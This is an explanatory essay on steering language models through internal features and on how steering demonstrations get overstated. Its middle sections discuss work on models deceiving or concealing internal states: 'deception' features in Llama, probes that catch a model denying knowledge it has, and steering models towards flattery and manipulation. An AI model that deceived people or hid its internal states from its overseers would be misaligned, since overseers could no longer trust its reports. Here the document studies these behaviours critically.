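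Shih and colleagues picked one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so their results can't show how often steering is as selective as it was in Llama.

Braun and colleagues found another reason to write "a direction for honesty" rather than "the direction for honesty". They computed steering vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts. The vectors worked about equally well, but some pairs were nearly at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

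### Side effects the label doesn't mention

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published a more systematic test on the same model, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which covers 29 features related to social bias and political views. Researchers varied the strength of each feature from −20 to 20 and measured the model's general knowledge, several kinds of social bias, and answers to political questions.

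Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Outside it, the model's scores fell sharply, and at the extremes the model could become unusable.

Even within the sweet spot, steering had what Anthropic calls off-target effects. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. A reader who knew only the label might have expected the gender bias score to fall. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender, and points out that an automatic label doesn't show which way a feature pushes the answers.

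On the political questions, turning up a feature for a "pro-life" stance raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label would suggest. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. Anyone choosing between the two by label to change what the model says about immigration would have picked the one with less effect. These figures seem to be percentage points, because Anthropic also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

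Despite the off-target effects, the labels were of some use in predicting what the features would do. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced anti-abortion answers by 47% and anti-immigration answers almost to zero, as most people would predict. Two features, one of them for considering multiple perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested. The link between abortion and immigration may come from the model's training data, since opinions on the two often go together in politics. In that case, the edit had an understandable effect that the feature's label didn't cover.

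Anthropic's study tested 29 features out of millions, used multiple-choice questions, and estimated each result from only ten answers per question. It also steered the model while the model was reading the question as well as while it was answering, which may have added to the side effects. When researchers shifted the political answers with written instructions instead of steering, they found similar off-target effects. That comparison was small, but it is a reason not to present side effects as unique to steering.

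An accurate sentence about the gender feature would be: "Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's scores for both gender bias and age bias." This is no harder to read than a sentence about gender alone. A claim that researchers "turned up the model's gender bias" leaves out the increase in age bias, which was larger.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

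Anyone can make a chatbot talk about a bridge by telling it to, so an instruction is the obvious baseline for judging whether steering is a useful way to control a model.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made this comparison on a large scale. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of features at each of two layers in two sizes of Gemma 2. They then tried to bring each concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests by steering, by further training and by instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the request and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

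$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{request}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose a steered model answers a question about savings in good English but spends half the reply on the bridge. With ratings of 2, 1 and 2, it scores 1.5. A model that only repeats "bridge" gets ratings of 2, 0 and 0, so it scores 0, although an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

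Instructions did best, followed by further training. Features from autoencoders weren't competitive and did worse than directions computed by subtracting one average activation from another. The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same kind of score, and instructions again beat steering. On its final set of 400 requests, the steered model scored 0.44, while an unsteered model told to mention the tower scored 1.67.

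Part of the problem may be the choice of feature, because AxBench relied on automatic labels to match concepts to features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used examples of the desired concept to choose and label features. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little computing power. So an autoencoder may contain good features for steering that its labels don't help people find. But this method needs labelled examples, and autoencoders were attractive partly because they avoided that need.

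Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of steering in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny" and selects the features to change. They asked two Llama models 171 exam questions from many subjects while steering the models towards 14 styles. A language model judged the answers' style and coherence.

| Model and method | Style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
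|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, instruction | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, unsteered | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, instruction | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the instruction did, so a demonstration that showed only the style would have made it look like the better method. But it also lowered the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The loss varied with the style. The smaller model still answered 61% of questions correctly when Sprejer and colleagues steered it to be concise, but only 25% when they steered it to be educational, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

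Steering works well for some purposes. Bas and Novak found that it slightly outperformed instructions for personality traits, with an average score of 90.8 out of 100 compared with 87.9, and for undesirable behaviours such as flattery and manipulation, with 71.3 compared with 69.4. It did much worse than instructions at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, scoring 51.4 compared with 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply biographical knowledge. Across all the behaviours, steered answers were also less relevant, scoring 44 for relevance compared with about 80 with instructions.

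Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an even clearer success, in which researchers steered a Llama model to answer in each of 32 languages. Steering with a difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100 for using the right language and giving a relevant answer, while instructions scored about 67. Steering with a direction built from autoencoder features scored only 42.3, but it used a different layer, which may explain part of the gap.

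Comparing steering with an instruction is fair only if the instruction is a good one. The survey includes a study that steered Gemma 2 2B while it judged whether sentences were positive or negative. Steering raised the score from 45 to 82 out of 100 with the worst of four prompts, but only from 86 to 89 with the best. A report that gave only the first result would be accurate but misleading, because switching from the worst prompt to the best, without steering, raised the score more than steering did.

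All of these comparisons measure usefulness. They are weak evidence of understanding, since people can write good instructions with no knowledge of a model's activations. How well a feature or direction performs against an instruction doesn't establish whether that feature or direction is part of how the model works.

### What the unaltered model uses

Pushing a feature far above its normal strength shows how the model behaves at that strength. The claim "Claude uses this feature to write about the bridge" is about normal conditions, so it needs evidence from normal conditions. The simplest test is to turn the feature off on texts where it is naturally active.

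A feature closely associated with an answer can have little effect on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B continued with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. They ranked features by how closely their activity was associated with the model's answers across many prompts. Turning off the top feature, the best candidate for the label "Turkish", barely changed the probability of that answer. Turning off the 23rd feature was an edit only a quarter of the size, but it raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

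Guo and colleagues picked this example after their main analysis to illustrate the point, but their wider results also support it. In four combinations of model and autoencoder, they calculated how sensitive the output was to small changes in a feature's activation. When turning off a feature affected the probability of the answer, this sensitivity correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on the feature's activity were right in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than a coin toss, probably because the activity-based method often predicts no change.

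The size of the push also matters. The push that restored Spanish translations in Llama was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations on scrambled and unscrambled prompts, and the one in Qwen was 77 times as large. When Shih and colleagues reduced both to the size of that difference, the effects almost disappeared, with scores of about 0.02 and 0.01. They also tried copying the model's own activation from the unscrambled prompt into the same single layer, which also did almost nothing. So the successful push didn't recreate the state that the model normally reaches at that layer when it translates.

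Templeton and colleagues pushed their transit feature far beyond its natural range, which limits what we can learn from the result about Claude's ordinary answers. The spider-to-ant swap described earlier was stronger evidence in this respect, because it exchanged two values that the model had computed itself.

Turning a feature off can also make it look irrelevant when the model does use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to the same answer. If researchers block one and another takes over, the output stays the same.

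### Control without understanding: a worked example

Even a direction that passes the turn-off test may not be the one the model uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen, and Lamsiyah and colleagues turned the argument into a small numerical example. The version below uses different numbers.

Suppose a model's activation has three numbers, and let $x$ stand for how much a text is about the bridge. The activation is

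$$h = (x,\; x,\; 0)$$

and the rest of the model adds the second and third numbers to decide how much to write about the bridge:

$$\text{output} = h_2 + h_3$$

The first number records $x$, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second number also records $x$, and it determines the output. The third would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The unaltered model therefore uses only the second number.

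Now suppose that researchers find a direction that joins the first and third numbers:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1,\; 0,\; 1)$$

Multiplying each number in $h$ by the matching number in $v$ and adding the results gives the strength of this direction, $x/\sqrt{2}$, which rises and falls exactly with $x$. The label would pass every check on ordinary text. The direction also looks good when researchers change its strength.

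| Experiment | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Text not about the bridge ($x = 0$) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Text about the bridge ($x = 2$) | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| $x = 0$, with $v$ raised to its strength at $x = 2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $x = 0$, with $v$ raised twice as far | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| $x = 2$, with $v$ removed | (1, 2, −1) | 1 |

Turning the direction up makes the model write about the bridge, and turning it off halves how much the model writes about the bridge. These effects would even satisfy Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, although the direction doesn't include the second number, which alone makes the unaltered model write about the bridge.

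The direction's first number makes it track $x$, and its third number lets it affect the output. Removing the direction from a text about the bridge sets the third number to −1, a value it never has in normal use, and this lowers the output.

Researchers can find the problem by testing the halves separately. If they set the first number to 0 on the text about the bridge, the output is still 2. The third number is already 0. The output falls to 0 only when they set the second number to 0.

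In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which numbers to separate. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where a language model works out which of two people a sentence refers to. They searched for a direction that controlled the answer and found one in a part of the model that, according to an earlier analysis, contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that similar directions probably exist in many places, because models contain many directions that later layers ignore.

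Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad and would also rule out explanations that most researchers would want to keep. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Neither group disputes the arithmetic above, but they disagree about how often anything like it occurs and what to call it.

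Makelov and colleagues also report a direction that passed further tests. They think the risk is lower in the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to, which is where Anthropic steered its features. The worked example is therefore not evidence that the bridge feature is an illusion, though it does show why successful steering can't rule that out.

### An edit that later steps use

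Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did reveal what a model was computing. They trained Qwen to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit, a 0 or a 1, that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the internal value of this bit but left the written text as it was.

If the model used the bit, it should apply the next move to the changed value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, the model's answer changed to match, which a push towards one fixed answer couldn't explain. The main result also held in Mistral, a model from a different developer.

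They then steered Qwen on the first version of the task in the ordinary way, with a direction averaged from correct examples. This produced the desired next state on 64% of new examples, but no more than about 13% of this push, measured by its squared length, lay in the part of the activation where they had found the bit. Someone who looked only at the answers might have thought that both methods worked by changing the bit. Shih and colleagues don't know how the rest of the push produced the answer, and allow that later layers may have converted it into a change to the bit.

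Knowing where the bit was stored didn't fully explain how the model updated it. In one version of the task, cutting a single connection between two tokens removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single part accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69%. These were small artificial tasks with known rules, and the researchers had trained the model to write out each state. There are no comparable known rules for how Claude should write about a bridge, so it is much harder to check whether an edit to the bridge feature changes a step in Claude's computation or just makes the word more likely.

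## Steering demonstrations taken as proof of understanding

When researchers steer a model towards a bridge, anyone can see that its answers have become odd. A demonstration is harder to judge when the answers are about something nobody can check, such as whether the model is conscious. An October 2025 experiment of this kind was publicized as a discovery about lying.

### Turning down "deception" in Llama

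In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), of the AI development company AE Studio, studied when language models claim to have experiences. They began with a prompt that doesn't mention consciousness but sets up a "self-referential feedback loop", telling the model to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked what the subjective experience was, if there was any. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported one in 66–100% of trials. Six of them almost never did so after a prompt about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial without preparation.

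The steering experiment used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, because outsiders can change its activations. Berg and colleagues gave it the same self-referential prompt, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to be as honest and direct as it could. They steered it with Goodfire's tools and show results for six features. Three have labels about deception, including "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". The other three have labels about pretending or role-play, such as "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature".

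In the main test, they changed two to four such features at once, chosen at random for each trial. Llama said it was conscious in 48 of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 8 of 50 with them turned up.

Berg and colleagues also changed each feature separately, with ten runs at each strength. The table gives the average for the six features, using chart data from the summary they published on their company's website.

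| Steering strength | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama says it is conscious | 85% | 75% | 43% | 30% | 15% | 20% | 10% |

Without steering, Llama generated claims of being conscious 30% of the time. This figure is the same for all six features, so it may come from a single set of ten runs. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap between 96% and 16% comes from turning the features down and how much from turning them up.

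In the most informative check, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering without the self-referential prompt. They used the Roman history prompt, the prompt about consciousness as a concept, or no preparation, with 20 trials for each. Llama never reported an experience, whether the features were amplified or suppressed, so suppressing them wasn't enough to make it claim consciousness.

### From the paper to the headline

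Tangermann covered the experiment for Futurism, a technology news site, under the headline "If You Turn Down an AI's Ability to Lie, It Starts Claiming It's Conscious". The article describes experiments on Claude, ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini, then reports that "the AIs" became far more likely to claim consciousness when researchers turned the features down. It attributes one of Llama's answers to an "unspecified chatbot".

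The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* is more careful. It names the Llama model, gives both percentages and mentions the self-referential prompt. But it describes the features as controlling the model's tendency to deceive or play a role, which is an interpretation of their labels.

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | After a self-referential prompt, Llama said yes in 96% of trials with the features down and 16% with them up | |
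| Abstract by Berg and colleagues | "suppressing deception features sharply increases the frequency of experience claims" | Llama isn't named |
| Article in The Decoder | Models claim experience most often "when they’re prevented from role-playing" | Turning down features becomes preventing a behaviour |
| Headline on the article by Tangermann | "If You Turn Down an AI's Ability to Lie, It Starts Claiming It's Conscious" | Features become an ability, Llama becomes "an AI", and the prompt disappears |

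Some of the overstatement began in the paper's abstract, which introduces experiments on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and then gives the steering result without mentioning that it came from Llama. A journalist who relied on the abstract would naturally think the researchers had steered GPT, Claude and Gemini too.

Berg and colleagues state clearly that they don't claim current models are conscious. Their website summary adds that the answers could reflect "sophisticated simulation" or imitation of the training data. Tangermann passes both points on to his readers. However, the disclaimer covers only consciousness, and the headline overclaims about lying instead. The researchers are much less guarded about lying. They suggest that the features may belong to a general "honesty axis", and warn that training models not to report experiences could teach them to conceal their internal states.

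### Whether Llama stopped lying

The case for the headline rests on Berg and colleagues' argument that Llama wasn't just playing a conscious character. If it were, they reason, turning up features for role-play should produce more claims of consciousness, but it produced fewer. They write that, "taken at face value", this implies that models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences.

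That argument assumes that turning up a feature labelled "roleplay" makes the model play roles. The competition feature that pushed a model towards war is a reason not to take this for granted. Turning up a feature that is active on text about an AI hiding that it is artificial might only make the model write about being artificial.

Some of the answers fit this explanation. With the features turned up, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". Pretence became a topic of its answers, much as the bridge became a topic of Claude's. Berg and colleagues chose these answers as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern was. Researchers could test the explanation by asking the steered model about unrelated matters, such as the weather, and counting how often it mentions illusions and fabrication.

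#### The TruthfulQA check

To look for independent evidence that the features affect honesty, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and the lower setting did better in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

This shows that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But the researchers compare two steered models and give no score for the unsteered one. Turning the features down may have made Llama more truthful. Alternatively, turning them up may have damaged its answers, as Auto Steer did on exam questions, while turning them down had little effect or even did some harm. The Decoder's statement that suppression made the answers "more accurate and honest" is therefore justified only as a comparison with amplification.

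A wrong answer on TruthfulQA isn't necessarily a lie either, because someone who believes a popular myth will repeat it sincerely. Berg and colleagues had a language model mark each answer as either "truthful" or "deceptive", which left no category for honest mistakes.

They also don't report what happens when unrelated features get a push of the same size. That comparison exposed the problem with the past-tense direction in Qwen, so it would be especially useful here. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Two interventions on three small models changed how the models described themselves, while accuracy on the benchmarks stayed the same except for one intervention on one test. The benchmarks' accuracy scores don't measure honesty, but the result suggests that a model's account of itself can change without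 a general change in how well it answers questions.

#### Safety training and imitation

Companies often train chatbots to deny being conscious, so turning the features down might weaken safety training in general. Berg and colleagues tested this with requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which safety training also discourages. With the features turned down, the scores for harmful content stayed at or near the minimum. This is evidence that turning them down doesn't switch off safety training as a whole, though it might still weaken the part about consciousness.

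Imitation is harder to rule out because people's writing about meditation and self-awareness is full of first-person reports of experience, and a model can continue text in that style without representing it as a performance. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that, in that case, features for role-play might be unrelated to the model's claims of experience.

One of their arguments against ordinary role-play doesn't depend on steering. When they asked the GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe their current state in five adjectives, the answers were more alike after the self-referential prompt than after the others. The average similarity was 0.657, compared with 0.628 after the prompt about Roman history. The difference is small, and the wording of the self-referential prompt may explain it, since typical answers included "focused", "present" and "self-referential", which all echo that wording.

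#### Changed beliefs

Kaiser and Enderby raise a different objection. They suggest that steering may have put Llama into a state in which it "believes" that it is sentient, rather than stopping it from lying about a belief it already had. Similarly, a person given a drug might confess to a crime because the drug made them honest or because it gave them a false memory, and the confession would sound the same in both cases.

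Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tried to measure such beliefs. They trained classifiers, simple formulas that predict from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question is yes or no. To separate what a model represents as true from what it is about to output, they included cases where they told the model always to answer "yes" or always "no". They also included questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to assemble firearms, that a model probably has but may have learned to deny having.

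The best classifier detected denials of this kind on new subjects. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about subjects such as fraud and hacking, the classifier gave a probability close to 1 that the true answer was yes. When the model denied being sentient, the classifier's output matched the denial. Across 51 questions, the average probability of "yes" for Qwen was 0.12 according to the model and 0.07 according to the classifier. For humans, the averages were 0.97 and 0.98. Two other classifiers were less reliable, and their outputs sometimes reflected the model's instructions instead of the truth.

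Kaiser and Enderby then tried a self-referential prompt similar to the one in the steering experiment. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model Berg and colleagues steered.

| Average probability of "yes" | Ordinary prompt | Self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer about itself | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's reading about Llama | 0.20 | 0.22 |
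| Llama's answer about humans | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Classifier's reading about humans | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The prompt made Llama twice as likely to affirm its own sentience, which is consistent with the original finding, but the classifier's output hardly changed, so this result shows no sign that the prompt revealed a hidden belief. The prompt also made Llama much less certain that humans are sentient, so it may have disrupted Llama's answers in general. Kaiser and Enderby found that much of the increase in Llama's affirmations of its own sentience came from a few questions, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

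These results weaken the claim that models secretly think they are conscious, but they don't settle what steering did. Kaiser and Enderby didn't steer any features, but they propose combining the two methods. Such an experiment would distinguish the explanations fairly well, provided Llama's spoken answer changes from no to yes.

| Explanation | Classifier before suppression | Classifier after suppression |
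|---|---|---|
| Llama stops lying | Yes | Yes |
| Llama's belief changes | No | Yes |
| Only Llama's answer changes | No | No |

The classifier reads the same activations that steering alters, so researchers would have to check that it still works on a steered model, for instance by asking questions with known answers.

"Belief" may also be too strong a word. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A prompt that mentions a "self-referential feedback loop" could be such a description. If what a model represents as true changes with every prompt, it may have no settled belief about consciousness to hide.

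An accurate report would be: "After a prompt about focusing on its own focus, Llama usually said it was conscious when researchers turned down features labelled deception and role-play, and usually said it wasn't when they turned them up. Without that prompt, it never claimed to be conscious." This is much longer than the headline, but a shorter version, such as "Changing a model's features changes whether it says it is conscious", would still have been accurate.

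### The argument over Golden Gate Claude

Researchers had already disagreed about who is responsible when such claims become exaggerated. In May 2024, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticised Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet paper the day it appeared, shortly before the public could try Golden Gate Claude.

Casper praised the experiments but thought the paper relied on hand-picked demonstrations. He had published ten predictions about it two weeks earlier, and judged that only the three most modest had come true. The paper hadn't shown, for example, that features were better than existing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He later said that a convincing test would fix a list of changes in advance, use features to make them, and compare the results with those of other methods. Otherwise researchers can look through millions of features and present whichever produce a striking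 effect. AxBench later compared features with other methods, and written instructions did best.

Casper's more serious charge was that the way Anthropic presented its research had led directly to a viral claim that interpretability would be solved. He thought it had also contributed to a policy memo that treated the problem as already solved. He wondered whether "safety washing" might explain the company's approach better than practical safety work did.

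Other researchers, including Neel Nanda, replied that Anthropic's team had been open about how much remained to be done. One reply cited a remark to the *New York Times* by Chris Olah, who leads the team. His mention of "lots of other challenges ahead" supports the defence, but in the same sentence he said that the thing that had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock", which a reader could easily take to mean that the hardest part was over.

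Casper agreed that the paper stated its limits well, but he thought that sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" probably contributed to public misconceptions. Specialists know this means that the method still finds some interpretable features when the model is large, but other readers may think it means that researchers can now interpret large models. Willison's phrase "millions of understandable features" is an example of this misunderstanding, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's wording influenced any policy.

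Another participant suggested that researchers write with possible misuse of their sentences in mind, but admitted this would be a burden. That seems reasonable for the few sentences most likely to be quoted on their own, such as those in the abstract and the title. It can't prevent every misuse, and the memo Casper mentioned was a poor example of one that careful wording could have prevented.

### A claim without a demonstration

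*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of AI, quotes a 2023 memo to the US president from the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm wrote that advocates of AI safety rules often describe models as "black boxes", but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It concluded that the integrity of open-source models was assured, and later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament.

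The statement to Parliament was Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, which the firm submitted to a House of Lords committee inquiry. The committee had published its report by 5 February 2024, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Both statements therefore came before Golden Gate Claude and the paper behind it, which can't have caused them. The firm didn't specify which advances it meant. Anthropic had published results on a small one-layer model in October 2023, but those didn't come close to resolving the problem for large models.

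A reader can trace the claim about the consciousness experiment to a measurement and see where each word changed. Andreessen Horowitz gave governments no such way to check its statement. Nanda said that "almost any researcher in machine learning" should have known the statement was false, and that it wasn't a reasonable misinterpretation. The replies to Casper made the same distinction and blamed the firm, not Anthropic's publicity.

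Some of the people behind the claim later conceded that it was wrong. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had also made the claim at a US Senate forum, and admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called it "clearly incorrect". According to the website If Anyone Builds It, neither the firm nor the other signatories are known to have tried to correct the record with either government. The website argues for its own position on AI, but the admissions don't depend on that position.

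### Fixing a fault without identifying it

People can also overestimate how well they understand a model after they fix one of its errors. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, on Llama 3.1 8B. Many models at the time said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked up descriptions of the parts of the model that were most active on the word "bigger", and found references to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity connected with dates and verses, Llama gave the right answer.

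Eliezer Yudkowsky began to applaud at the end, but noted that knowing roughly what millions of parts relate to isn't the same as knowing everything about what one of them means. The repair supports the explanation about dates and verses. A convincing case would also need tests of whether suppressing unrelated parts leaves the answer wrong, and whether the same repair works for other pairs of numbers.

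In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers make repairs of this kind. The participants were given two faults to correct in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words. In one task, text placed over a picture led CLIP to name the wrong object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it choose a lower-status job.

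The participants first saw a list of the features that contributed most to CLIP's answer, with example pictures for each. Then they got a slider that could remove a feature, leave it alone or double its strength. One participant saw "zebra" fall from 72% to 11% and "banana", the right answer, rise to 80%.

All eight participants corrected both faults. But one, whom Labarta and colleagues call P7, corrected the first without recognising that text was the problem or identifying the feature responsible. P7 tried different changes, watched the answers and succeeded on the fourth attempt. Two other corrections came from participants who had recognised the fault but not identified the feature behind it.

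Someone can change a model's wrong answer without knowing what any of the features represent, because the list already puts the features that contribute most to that answer at the top. They can turn off likely candidates one by one until the answer changes. Labarta and colleagues point out that this ranking may have encouraged the participants to suppress features, which seven of the eight did.

Only one participant realised that the slider multiplied a feature's strength. The other seven thought, for instance, that it changed the model's permanent weights or trained the model further. These participants were specialists, and they could control the model quite well despite misunderstanding what the slider did.

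After using the slider, six of the eight participants came to base their trust in the explanations on how the model had responded. One called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis". Such a correction is better evidence than a plausible-sounding explanation alone, but other hypotheses could also explain it. Most participants seem to have recognised this, since five mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked. One pointed out that a feature might influence others, and another wanted to see results for a full set of test pictures before trusting the tool.

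The study by Labarta and colleagues was too small, and its task too easy, to show how often people repair models they don't understand. The researchers chose two obvious faults whose causes they already knew, and every participant succeeded, so there was no way to compare people who understood the fault with people who didn't. Participants always looked at the explanations before using the slider, so practice may account for some of the change in their trust. They corrected individual pictures, and the researchers didn't test whether the corrections would work on other pictures.

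The study by Labarta and colleagues used CLIP, an image model, and its eight participants all worked in machine learning. The researchers know of only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects the people who use or see it. One tested, with 12 people, whether a tool for exploring features was usable. The other measured how much emotion 190 people noticed in steered text. None of the three studies tested whether members of the public who watch a steering demonstration then believe that researchers understand the model.

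## Which qualifications to keep

An accurate sentence about a feature is often longer than an exaggerated one, and a headline has room for about a dozen words, so the writer has to leave something out. Many writers also fear that qualifications bore readers or make the research look weak. Researchers have tested whether this happens with news about health and official statistics.

### What qualifications cost

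In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues asked where exaggeration enters science news. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

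| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories after an exaggerated release | News stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause, based on a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about humans, based on animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration didn't clearly attract more coverage. For claims about cause, 57% of the exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Scientists who overstate their results to a press office may also overstate them to reporters.

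Journalists tend to tone down scientific claims, according to *Study shows journalists tend to temper—not exaggerate—scientific claims* (2022). Poynter says the researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and papers. They suspect that journalists replace precise numbers with words such as "roughly" to make a story easier to read. Both findings can be true if reporters are fairly cautious on average but repeat exaggerations that a press office has approved. The coverage of Anthropic's two methods for reading activations fits this account, because the wording changed most between the paper and the company's summary.

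The randomised trial *Claims of causality in health news* tested whether caveats in press releases reach news stories. Adams, Challenger and colleagues suggested changes to press releases, including statements about whether the study being reported could establish cause and effect. About 20% of news stories included such a statement if the press release did, and almost none did otherwise. The caveats didn't reduce news coverage.

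So about four in five stories left out the caveat. By contrast, in the 2014 study, more than 80% of stories didn't exaggerate the main claim when the press release stated it as the paper did. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest putting the most important qualifications in the main claim, where a reporter can't drop them without rewriting it.

#### Interest and trust

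Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, tested how readers respond to caveats. In their first experiment, 164 people read short stories, such as one reporting that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Some versions ended with a general caveat that more research was needed. Others also gave a specific reason, such as that the empathy test was quite simple.

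The general caveat lowered readers' estimates of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific one by about 19. Neither changed interest in the story by as much as half a point. A separate group found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats as without.

Editors might still reject a story that readers would enjoy, so Bott and colleagues also ran a mock newsroom. They gave 29 journalism students 40 minutes to judge which press releases deserved a news article. Caveats made no detectable difference to the students' decisions. Only 17 of the 323 reasons students gave for their decisions about releases with caveats concerned the caveat. They more often mentioned appeal, novelty or the size of the audience. Working editors may be less tolerant of caveats than students.

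Readers' trust depends on how a writer expresses uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a figure with a range, for example that unemployment had fallen by 116,000 "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)". Others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Compared with stating no uncertainty, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary), and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

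A test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website found that giving a range did not reduce trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. But according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 8–20% of participants in some earlier studies took a range as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

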